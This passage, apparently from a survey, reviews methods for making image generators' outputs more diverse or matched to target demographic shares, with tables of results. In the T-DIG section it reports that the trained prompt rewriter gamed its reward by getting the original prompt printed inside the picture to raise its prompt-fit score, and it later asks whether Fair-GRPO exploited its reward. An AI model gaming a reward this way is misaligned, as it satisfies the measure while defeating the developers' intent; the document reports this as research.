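new x = x − η (τ × gradient of U + x) + √(2η) × fresh noise

The gradient term moves x to where the prompt has a weaker effect. τ sets the weight given to this, and η sets the step size. Subtracting a little of x and adding fresh noise keeps the result close to ordinary starting noise. Without the fresh noise, the Vendi score in one test fell from 4.69 to 4.53. A single adjustment is usually enough and adds about 3% to the generation time.

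Guidance multiplies the difference that U measures, so it has less effect when generation starts where U is small. Li and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 at guidance strengths from 3.5 to 7.5. Stronger guidance reduced recall and the Vendi score with and without DivIn, but both scores were higher with DivIn at every strength. DivIn therefore offsets some of the loss from guidance.

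They also compared DivIn with the earlier methods, using ten pictures per ImageNet category for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and four per prompt for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Interval guidance, one of the guidance schedules, applies guidance only in the middle of sampling:

| Method | Vendi score, SD 1.4 (out of 10) | FID, SD 1.4 (lower is better) | Vendi score, SD 3.5 (out of 4) | ImageReward, SD 3.5 |
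|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 4.27 | 16.70 | 1.80 | 0.544 |
| Particle guidance | 4.40 | 17.52 | not tested | not tested |
| CADS | 4.38 | 16.36 | 1.88 | 0.537 |
| Interval guidance | 4.59 | 15.53 | 1.96 | 0.521 |
| DivIn | 4.69 | 16.16 | 1.86 | 0.534 |
| DivIn and interval guidance | 4.73 | 15.88 | 1.97 | 0.501 |

Of the single methods, DivIn had the highest Vendi score on the older model, but CADS and interval guidance both scored higher on the newer one, Stable Diffusion 3.5. The ranking also depends on the settings. With more prompt noise, CADS scored 4.83 on the older model, compared with DivIn's 4.69, and had an FID of 16.47. All the gains on Stable Diffusion 3.5 are small, and even the best batch of four has about as much variety as two distinct pictures.

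### Using photographs as a reference

Any difference between images can raise their Vendi score, including odd camera angles. *Improving Geo-diversity of Generated Images with Contextualized Vendi Score Guidance* (Askari Hemmat, Hall and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that steers sampling toward a higher Vendi score, calculated from CLIP features, and uses example photographs from a region to bring the variety closer to what exists there. For cooking pots in Africa, the reference would be photographs of African cooking pots.

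Steering by the Vendi score alone varied the type and position of the objects, and adding the example photographs improved the results further. Recall rose with little or no loss of quality or prompt fit, both on average and in the region with the worst results. The method still depends on who chooses the photographs. If all the pots in them came from restaurants, the program would have no example of a pot from an ordinary home. CLIP is also a poor measure of how well a picture represents a place, as Basu, Babu and Pruthi found.

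### A comparison with prompt rewriting

*DiverseVAR* (Park, Phunyaphibarn and colleagues, 2025) deals with a different type of generator, which predicts a coarse version of the picture and then adds finer and finer detail. One such model, Infinity, often draws nearly identical pictures for the same prompt. Adding noise to the prompt, as in CADS, made the pictures much more varied but also damaged them. DiverseVAR therefore adds a repair step, which keeps only the coarse layout of a partly finished picture and generates the detail again with the intact prompt. This makes generation about 24% slower than with Infinity alone.

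They compared this with having a language model rewrite the prompt. The prompts came from MJHQ-30K, a collection of Midjourney pictures, and from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. Each prompt had ten pictures:

| Method | Vendi score, MJHQ-30K | ImageReward, MJHQ-30K | Vendi score, MS-COCO | ImageReward, MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity | 4.10 | 1.22 | 4.41 | 1.16 |
| Prompt rewriting | 4.74 | 1.25 | 5.54 | 1.12 |
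| Noise in the prompt | 7.68 | 0.49 | 8.13 | 0.39 |
| DiverseVAR | 6.07 | 1.08 | 6.68 | 1.04 |
| DiverseVAR and rewriting | 5.82 | 1.21 | 6.50 | 1.09 |

Rewriting added much less variety than DiverseVAR but kept more of the quality. Combining the two gave nearly as much variety as DiverseVAR alone, with better quality. Park and colleagues attribute the small gain from rewriting to the detail already in many prompts, which leaves a rewriter little to change. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since expansion helped short prompts more than long ones. The comparison with DiverseVAR is therefore weak evidence about a prompt like "a cookie", to which a rewriter can add far more.

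### Different in which respect?

A general similarity measure can reward the wrong differences. Li, Singh and Grover (2024), in *PopAlign*, point out that pictures of white male doctors can count as diverse if they differ in hairstyle, camera angle, lighting and background. These pictures are more varied than copies of one picture, but they don't address the objection that the generator draws only white men.

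A general measure of diversity can give a higher score to a batch of only men than to one that includes women. Suppose one batch shows four male doctors in very different settings, with a similarity of 0.4 between any two pictures. Another shows two men and two women in the same pose against the same wall, with a similarity of 0.9. The first batch has a Vendi score of 3.26 and the second 1.42, so a program that maximised this score would choose the four men. If the measure compared only gender, the first batch would score 1 and the second 2.

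Neither score is wrong, because a photographer might want four settings for the same doctor. The measure has to reflect the kind of variety someone wants, but a general set of features determines which differences count regardless of what that person wants.

### Asking for a kind of variety

T-DIG lets the user type what should vary, such as "dog breeds", after seeing an ordinary batch. A language model then writes a new prompt for each picture, and an unchanged image generator draws from these prompts. T-DIG is therefore a form of prompt rewriting, but its training rewards variety across the whole batch.

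Khanuja and colleagues trained the language model with GRPO on 76,089 combinations of a prompt and a request. Another model wrote most of the requests, using human-written ones as examples. The reward is the Vendi score of four pictures, rescaled to between 0 and 1. They calculated it with TPIPS, a model that measures how similar two pictures are in a respect specified in text, such as lighting or pose. All four pictures start from the same noise, so any difference between them comes from the prompts.

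Training on this reward alone nearly doubled the measured variety, from 0.333 to 0.617, but the pictures stopped matching the original prompt. A penalty for poor prompt fit fixed this, but the rewritten prompts grew to 123 words on average. After the researchers added a length penalty, the model learned to have the original prompt printed inside the picture, which raised the prompt-fit score. They stopped this by adding a penalty for pictures that people would like less.

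For the test, 58 people used T-DIG and supplied 405 requests of their own. These are the results for Qwen-Image, with both kinds of variety on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Method | Variety in the requested respect | General variety | Change in prompt fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 0.124 | 0.194 | none |
| Selection from 128 candidates | 0.168 | 0.263 | −0.4% |
| CADS | 0.293 | 0.540 | −9.1% |
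| T-DIG before training | 0.268 | 0.300 | −3.3% |
| T-DIG | 0.379 | 0.452 | −3.3% |

CADS produced the most general variety, but T-DIG produced more of the variety people had asked for. This supports the objection about the doctors, though the test favours T-DIG because CADS had no access to the requests. The row for T-DIG before training is a fairer comparison, because the untrained language model got the same request and instructions. It achieved more than half of the gain, so much of the benefit comes from stating what should vary.

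T-DIG was also trained on the measure in the second column, so the human ratings are a better check. Raters who did not know which method had made each batch scored its variety in the requested respect out of 10. Depending on the generator, T-DIG got 7.4 to 8.3, the untrained version 5.6 to 6.9, and ordinary sampling 2.4 to 3.9.

A request for variety is also a short description that leaves details open. One person who asked for different yukatas, a type of light kimono, got garments in different colours but nearly the same style. Another asked for different artistic styles and got different outfits. Someone who asked for different animals expected their sizes and poses to vary too, but acknowledged not having asked for that. Users can try again with more precise words, but some requests failed because of the image generator. For example, the camera angle often stayed the same however people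 asked.

### Shares and single pictures

None of these methods lets a developer set the share of each kind of picture. Suppose a generator draws round, star-shaped and square cookies at rates of 70%, 20% and 10%, and a program accepts only batches in which no shape repeats. In accepted batches of two, 46% of the cookies will be round, 35% stars and 20% squares. In accepted batches of three, each shape will make up a third. The shares therefore depend on the batch size.

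Real particle guidance pushes outputs apart less strictly, but Corso and colleagues acknowledge that its usual form also changes how often each kind of picture appears. They describe a version that preserves the original shares but requires extra training. That version would keep the cookies at 70%, 20% and 10%, so it would not help a developer who wanted a different mix. Asking for a mix in the prompt doesn't guarantee the shares either. A T-DIG user who asked for women of different races got two Asian women in a batch of four.

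These methods do little for someone who sees only one picture. The Vendi score of a single picture is always 1, and particle guidance has no other pictures to push it away from. CADS and DivIn can still change which picture appears, so different users might get different doctors for the same prompt, but each user would see only one doctor and wouldn't know what the others got.

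## Training and sampling toward a stated distribution

A developer might want half of a generator's pictures of engineers to include women. This is a distribution-level target, meaning a goal for a set of outputs. Rewarding each picture separately works poorly for such a target, because the average reward is highest when every picture is of the best-scoring kind. Several methods instead start from the desired shares and train a generator toward them, steer a batch toward them, or select from an unchanged generator's outputs to match them.

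### Half of the biographies

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) tried the idea early on text in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*. They started with the language model GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies. Only 7.4% of the biographies it wrote were about women, and the researchers wanted 50%.

They stated this as a constraint on an average. Let φ(x) be 1 if biography x is about a woman and 0 otherwise. The average of φ over the new model's outputs should then be 0.5. Many distributions satisfy this, including one that alternates between a single biography of a woman and a single biography of a man. Khalifa and colleagues therefore chose the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the original model a. It has the form:

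p(x) = a(x) exp(λ φ(x)) / Z

Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and λ is chosen so that the average matches the target. Here exp(λ) is 0.926 / 0.074, or about 12.5, so every biography of a woman gets about 12.5 times its old weight before rescaling. The proportions within each group stay the same, so if a third of the women were athletes before, a third still are.

This formula also gives the optimum for a reward with a KL penalty, with a reward of 1 for women and β = 1/λ. Here the target determines λ, whereas a developer who picks β first has to accept whatever share results. For example, a weight of 9 raises a 10% share of women to 50% but raises a 50% share to 90%.

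To find λ, the program samples many texts from the original model, weights them by exp(λφ) and adjusts λ until the weighted average is close to the target. The formula can only compare existing texts, so a second stage trains a copy of the model to generate new ones. The copy is trained on sampled texts, each weighted by how much more likely it is under the target distribution than under the model that generated it. Whenever the copy gets closer to the target distribution than the model supplying the samples, the copy replaces it as the source of samples, which helps when the desired texts are rare.

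The first row below comes from one experiment, and the other four come from a second experiment with all four targets at once:

| Biographies about | Before | Target | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 7% | 50% | 36% |
| People in science | 1.5% | 40% | 20% |
| People in art | 10% | 40% | 32% |
| People in business | 11% | 10% | 10% |
| People in sports | 20% | 10% | 12% |

Every share moved in the right direction, but the large increases fell well short of their targets. Both stages could have contributed to the shortfall. Khalifa and colleagues stopped adjusting λ once the squared error was below 0.01, which allows an error of up to 10 percentage points in a single share. Training the copy must account for the rest. The four profession targets were also hard to meet because they add up to 100%, which leaves no room for politicians or anyone else unless a biography can count toward two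 professions.

Combining the two kinds of goal was harder still. When the model was supposed to write only about scientists, half of them women, 75% of its biographies were about scientists and 29% were about women.

### Relabelling a batch of pictures

*Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (Shen, Du and colleagues, 2023) turns a target distribution into a training loss for image generators, called the distributional alignment loss. The program generates a batch of pictures for one prompt, and a classifier estimates the probability of each label for each picture. The program then relabels the batch to meet the target, changing the labels as little as possible, and trains the generator toward the new labels.

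If a batch of pictures shows eight men and two women and the target is 50% each, three of the men have to become women. If the classifier gives a picture a probability f of showing a woman, changing its label from "man" to "woman" adds √2 × (1 − 2f) to the total distance between the classifier's estimates and the labels. That is 0.28 for a man with f = 0.4 and 1.13 for one with f = 0.1. Relabeling the three men whom the classifier is least sure about therefore gives the smallest total distance. Finding the assignment of labels that minimizes this total is called optimal transport.

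A fixed split into five men and five women would be too strict, though. A generator that drew women exactly half the time would produce five in a batch of ten only 25% of the time, and training would keep correcting batches that had nothing wrong with them. Shen and colleagues instead draw the ten labels at random from the target distribution, find the cheapest assignment, and average over many draws. For the example, this gives:

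| Picture | Estimated probability of "woman" | How often the assigned label is "woman" | Training label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (woman) | 0.95 | 99.9% | woman |
| 2 (woman) | 0.90 | 98.9% | woman |
| 3 (man) | 0.40 | 94.5% | woman |
| 4 (man) | 0.30 | 82.8% | woman |
| 5 (man) | 0.20 | 62.3% | woman |
| 6 (man) | 0.10 | 37.7% | man |
| 7 (man) | 0.08 | 17.2% | man |

Pictures 8 to 10 are also men and keep their labels. Three men still get new labels, but the program skips pictures whose label is too uncertain. With a threshold of 80%, it would skip pictures 5 and 6, so training would push only two men toward becoming women.

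The rest of the method keeps the generator from changing more than necessary. A frozen copy of the original generator draws a picture from the same starting noise as the generator being trained, and a second loss penalises differences between the two pictures. This penalty is strongest when the original picture already has the right label and weakest on the faces that need to change. A third loss keeps the faces close to photographs of real people. Training through all the denoising steps also needed a correction, because the exact gradient became so large and erratic that the loss did not fall in 1,000 training steps.

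Shen and colleagues report that the method markedly reduced gender bias, racial bias and bias in combinations of the two for prompts that name occupations. The effect carried over to styles and settings absent from training, such as an oil painting of a philosopher reading. Retraining only the part of the generator that processes the prompt worked best, but even learning five vectors placed in front of the prompt removed much of the gender bias. They also approximately reached a target of 75% young and 25% old people while balancing gender and race, which shows that the method can work with unequal target shares.

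### Preferring one set to another

PopAlign is trained on comparisons between whole sets of pictures. Useful comparisons are hard to get from a very skewed generator, because two ordinary batches would differ so little that a judge could hardly choose between them. Li and colleagues found only six women in 100 pictures that the generator SDXL made for "doctor", and none in 100 for "engineer".

They therefore made the better set artificially, by adding words such as "female" or "Asian male" to each of 300 neutral prompts. They labeled the resulting pictures the winning set and the pictures from the unchanged prompts the losing set. A face detector and a classifier removed pictures that did not clearly match their prompts, including many of astronauts whose helmets hid their faces.

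Li and colleagues assume that the probability of preferring set X to set Y is σ(r(X) − r(Y)), where r is a reward for a whole set and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Because the generator draws each picture independently, the log probability of a set is the sum of the log probabilities of its pictures. This let them derive a simpler training objective that handles one picture at a time, raising the probability of pictures from preferred sets and lowering that of pictures from rejected sets.

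A picture of a male engineer can therefore count as good or bad depending on which set it came from. The 50% figure isn't in the final formula and enters only through the mix of pictures in the winning sets. The formula also has no equivalent of Khalifa and colleagues' λ, which is adjusted until the generator reaches a particular share.

Li and colleagues first tried PopAlign's objective on three bell curves containing about 67%, 24% and 9% of the samples. The preference data covered only the first and third. PopAlign balanced those two and kept the middle one, which ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred samples lost. On the image generator SDXL, PopAlign reduced the measured discrepancy by 0.233 for gender and 0.408 for race, with similar picture quality.

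### Counting the batch

The simplest way to reward a distribution is to count. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HoloFair*, adapted GRPO, the method that compares the rewards of pictures in a group, and called the result Fair-GRPO. The program generates N = 20 pictures for a prompt and classifies them by gender, age and race. If Nₖ of the pictures belong to category k, each of them gets the base reward:

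log [(N − Nₖ + ε) / (Nₖ + ε)]

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. With 16 men and four women, the reward is 1.39 for each woman and −1.39 for each man. With ten of each, every reward is 0. In general, the average reward for a batch with a share q of women is (1 − 2q) log [q / (1 − q)], which is 0 when q is one half and negative otherwise. A balanced batch is therefore optimal, which no fixed reward for women or men could achieve.

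For attributes with more than two categories, the program subtracts the average base reward over the categories. It then limits each result to between −5 and 5 and adds up the rewards for the three attributes. Because of the subtraction, a group that already has its equal share can still get a negative reward. In a batch with racial groups of 12, 4, 2, 1 and 1, the group of four has its equal share of 20%, but its pictures get a reward of −0.43. Chen and colleagues also give a version for other targets, log [(N pₖ + ε) / (Nₖ + ε)], where pₖ is the desired share. This reward is zero for any category that matches its target, so a batch of 15 young and five old people would satisfy a 75/25 target.

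The tests used neutral prompts and prompts with one of nine adjectives, such as "intelligent" or "poor". The overall index runs from 0 to 1, is based on normalised entropy, and gives heavy weight to the adjectives that produced the least variety. Fair-GRPO raised the index from 0.52 to 0.68 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and from 0.66 to 0.79 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. CLIPScore rose slightly for both models.

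The average hides some failures. The entropies for gender in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium can be converted back into the share of the less common gender, although they do not show which gender that was:

| Adjective in the prompt | Entropy before | Entropy after | Less common gender before | Less common gender after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aggressive | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.5% | 9% |
| intelligent | 0.17 | 0.44 | 2.5% | 9% |
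| poor | 0.62 | 0.84 | 15% | 27% |
| professional | 0.84 | 0.74 | 27% | 21% |
| successful | 0.40 | 0.31 | 8% | 5.5% |

Gender was already almost perfectly balanced for neutral prompts before training (0.99). Training a generator to balance "a person" made the balance worse for "a successful person", so balancing the first prompt does not guarantee balance for the second. The results for "aggressive" and "intelligent" improved but are still far from equal shares.

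Chen and colleagues argue that the generator did not simply learn to exploit the reward, because the index rose as the reward did. This is weak evidence, since the same classifiers produced both scores. If a classifier mislabels a picture during training, it would also mislabel that picture in the test.

### Steering a batch without retraining

Training fixes the target in advance. *Inference-Time Attribute Distribution Alignment for Unconditional Diffusion* (Luan, Ng and Ling, 2026) leaves the generator unchanged and lets the user set a target for each batch. The program generates a batch and averages the classifier's probabilities over the pictures. It then calculates the KL divergence from the target and works backward through the denoising steps to find a small push at each one that would reduce the divergence. It applies the pushes, generates the batch again from the same noise, and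 repeats the process about ten times. A penalty on large pushes keeps the pictures realistic.

They tested this on generators that take no prompt, including one that draws faces. Total variation distance is the share of pictures that would need a different label to match the target:

| Target | Ordinary sampling | Particle guidance | Luan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three age groups, equal | 21% | 15% | 2% |
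| Two genders, equal | 4% | 4% | 0.5% |
| Four racial groups, equal | 56% | 37% | 3% |
| Four racial groups, 40/30/20/10 | 41% | 27% | 4% |
| All 24 combinations, equal | 57% | 44% | 11% |

Particle guidance here pushed the batch toward the target instead of pushing the pictures apart. It was less accurate than Luan and colleagues' method and usually damaged the pictures badly, whereas that method slightly improved the pictures' FID.

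Each round of the method needs a forward pass and a backward pass that takes two to three times as long, so 10 to 12 rounds take roughly 30 to 48 times as long as ordinary sampling. The method also needs access to the generator's internals and a reasonably large batch. Luan and colleagues used 20 to 24 faces for a single attribute and 72 for combinations of attributes, with three faces per combination. They leave guidance in prompted models to future work, so it is still uncertain how well the method would work for a prompt such as "a doctor".

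### Choosing from what comes out

Many commercial generators give users no access to their internals, but users can request more pictures than they need and keep only some of them. Jiang, Austern and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing*, worked out how to do this with as few requests as possible. Their basic method draws a list of desired labels from the target distribution, then requests pictures until it can fill the list, choosing at random among those with the same label.

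The method doesn't need to know the generator's own shares, but they determine the cost. If qₖ is the target share of kind k and pₖ the generator's share, a single picture takes on average:

expected requests = Σ qₖ / pₖ

For a generator that draws 80% men and a target of 50%, the average number of requests per picture is 0.5/0.8 + 0.5/0.2 = 3.125. Larger sets need fewer requests per picture because surplus pictures of one kind can fill places later in the list. The average then approaches the largest of the ratios qₖ/pₖ, which is 2.5 here. At SDXL's rate of six female doctors in 100, it would be about 8.3 for the same target. If the generator never draws female engineers, repeated requests cannot reach a target that includes them.

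Selection usually needs fewer requests than steering by Luan and colleagues' method. For four racial groups with equal targets, selection would need more than 30 requests per picture only if the rarest group made up less than about 0.8% of the outputs. Among pictures of women, selection also keeps the mix the generator would have drawn anyway, which is the property that Khalifa and colleagues wanted in theory.

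Jiang and colleagues tested three recent generators on portraits of people working in medicine, with a target of equal shares for 16 combinations of gender, age and race. With a neutral prompt, 1,000 pictures from HiDream-O1-Image covered only three combinations, all of them young women. A prompt that told the generator to choose a combination at random covered five. When each prompt named a randomly chosen combination, all 16 appeared, and 97% of the pictures matched their prompts. Selecting from these pictures brought the distribution very close to the target and took about three to five requests per picture, depending on the generator.

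Photographs of three people were harder. Even when the prompt specified the numbers of men and women, young and old, and each racial group, only 22% of HiDream's pictures matched the request. Another 40% or so showed a different combination that was also on the list of targets, so they were still usable for selection.

A generator can produce the right share of each group, such as one young Asian woman in every 16 portraits, and still draw nearly the same woman each time. Jiang and colleagues also used these portraits to build test sets for face recognition, treating every picture as a different person. When two portraits showed the same combination of gender, age and race, the face-recognition program classified them as the same person 95% of the time for HiDream, 83% for Qwen-Image and 4% for FLUX.2-dev.

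### Who chooses the target

Jiang and colleagues let the user decide which target is right. The 2026 survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* found that papers on these generators seldom justify the ideal they measure against, such as an equal split by gender. It argues that equal shares and real-world shares both rest on a judgment about what is fair, and that researchers should explain that judgment and its trade-offs.

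The choice has visible consequences even for a batch of four. Seshadri and colleagues' generator drew women in 10% of its pictures of engineers. The table shows how often four pictures would include no women under different targets, and how many requests selection would need for a single picture:

| Target | Women | Chance that four pictures show no women | Requests per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
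| No change | 10% | 66% | 1 |
| US workforce | 16% | 50% | 2.5 |
| All training pictures of engineers | 25% | 32% | 3.3 |
| Equal shares | 50% | 6% | 5.6 |

The best argument for equal shares is that a picture of an engineer can influence who people think belongs in the job, and past hiring is a poor guide to who does. Equal shares also need no statistics, so a developer can apply them to "a friend" as easily as to "an engineer". But they depend heavily on the list of categories. Chen and colleagues merged a widely used list of seven racial groups into five. Under equal shares, this raises white people's share from 14% to 20% and lowers the combined share of Middle Eastern and Latino people from 29% to 20%. Chen and colleagues also use three age groups, under 30, 30 to 59, and 60 or over, so equal shares for "a professional person" would make one in three people 60 or older.

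Anyone can check workforce or population figures, and pictures that match them will not mislead viewers who treat the pictures as information about the world. Generators are often far from these figures. The survey cites a study by Naik and Nushi in which only eight of 43 occupations came within five percentage points of the US figures. But someone still has to choose a country and a year, and there is no obvious choice for a generator used worldwide. Matching the figures also reproduces the effects of whatever kept women out of engineering, and half of all four-picture batches of engineers would still contain only men.

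A researcher who wants to know whether a generator learned its data accurately should compare its outputs with that data, because a comparison with any other target would also count differences between the data and that target as the generator's errors. The training data is harder to defend as a target for a generator that the public uses. It records who appears in photographs on the web and how people caption them, so even the target share of women depends on which captions the developer counts.

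The fourth possibility is to let each user decide. A textbook publisher, a statistician and a film-maker can have good reasons to want different shares, and steering and selection can both produce these without retraining. But most people who type "an engineer" will not specify a distribution, so the developer still has to supply a default. Leaving the generator unchanged is also a default, and it gives these users 10%. Luan and colleagues warn that people could use this control to strengthen a skew, or to make pictures look balanced in one respect while hiding a problem in another.

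These arguments support different targets for different products. Equal shares seem easier to defend in a tool that illustrates stories or lessons, while published figures seem easier to defend in one presented as showing what a workforce looks like. In either case, the developer can state the target so that users can at least disagree with it.

A stated target does not specify how close a generator must come to it. Among papers that measure the distance from an ideal, the survey finds few that also set a limit for passing. According to the survey, Shen and colleagues give a clear target but no cut-off. Without a cut-off, any reduction in a skew can be called a success. A useful limit also has to allow for chance. If a generator drew women exactly half the time, a batch of 20 would contain seven or fewer women, or 13 or more, in about a quarter of cases. Estimating a share near 50% to within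 five points takes nearly 400 pictures.

### Errors and categories

Every method here except PopAlign's final training step relies on labels for individual pictures, and a biased classifier skews the result. If a classifier mistakes 10% of women for men but never the reverse, a generator whose pictures it labels as 50% women actually draws about 56% women. Chen and colleagues' classifiers were right about gender for 98% of generated test pictures, age for 95%, race for 92%, and all three together for 90%.

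How a method uses the classifier also affects people who do not fit neatly into its categories. Shen and colleagues' loss starts with the faces classified with the least confidence and trains the generator to make them clearly male or clearly female. This should make androgynous faces rarer, even if the shares of men and women match the target. Luan and colleagues' formula has the opposite weakness. It averages probabilities, so a batch of ten ambiguous faces, each rated 50% likely to be a woman, would meet a 50/50 target perfectly.

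Merging categories also hides any imbalance within the merged group. Chen and colleagues combined Middle Eastern and Latino people into "Others" because annotators disagreed most about these groups and classifiers often misidentified them. A model could then satisfy the reward even if everyone it generated in that group looked Latino.

### Combinations of attributes

A batch can also be balanced on every attribute but badly skewed in how the attributes combine. Ten young women and ten old men, for example, are balanced on gender and age but include no old women or young men. Fair-GRPO would give this batch the highest possible score for gender because it counts each attribute separately. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and propose rewarding combinations in future work, but their categories make 30 combinations, so a group of 20 pictures could not contain them all.

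Selection can target combinations directly, but the rarest one determines how many requests are needed. If 16 combinations must have equal shares and one appears in 0.5% of the outputs, a large set would require about 12.5 requests per picture. Jiang and colleagues therefore combined selection with prompts that name the combination.

### Prompts that settle the answer

Some short prompts restrict attributes they don't mention. Equal shares of men and women would be wrong for "a nun", just as a mix of ethnicities was wrong for Gemini's images of wartime German soldiers. To suit every prompt, the target distribution would have to depend on the prompt. Jiang and colleagues' mathematics allows this, but they mostly use one fixed target, and someone would still have to specify how the target depends on the prompt.

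A fixed target may be riskier in a trained generator than in a sampling program, which can switch the target off for one request if that request is recognised as an exception. Shen and colleagues' correction spread to prompts and styles outside the training set. They wanted this for a philosopher in an oil painting, but it could also affect prompts where the target may not fit, such as a medieval bishop. Chen and colleagues tested Fair-GRPO on portraits of a person described by at most one adjective and on five everyday scenes and objects, such as a café and a park bench, so their results don't show whether training distorts historical scenes.

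### A single picture

When someone asks for one picture, a 50% target can only be a probability. It applies across everyone who makes the same request, so only the company or an auditor who collects many pictures can check it.

A trained generator needs no extra work to handle such a request. Steering needs a batch, so a service would have to generate pictures that the user never sees or combine requests from several users. A selection program samples a label first, then requests pictures until one fits. If 80% of the generator's pictures show men, this takes 1.25 requests on average when the label is "man" and five when it is "woman".

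A service that returns four pictures can either draw each gender label independently or fix the split. If it draws each label independently with a probability of 50%, all four people will have the same gender in one batch out of eight. Always returning two men and two women prevents this, and someone looking for an illustration would probably prefer it. For a test set, however, an exact split can be a mistake. Jiang and colleagues found that making the 16 combinations appear as equally often as possible in a set of 50 HiDream portraits reduced the measured rate of false matches from 6.4% to 4.7%, because such a set contains fewer pairs of people from the same group than independent draws would produce.
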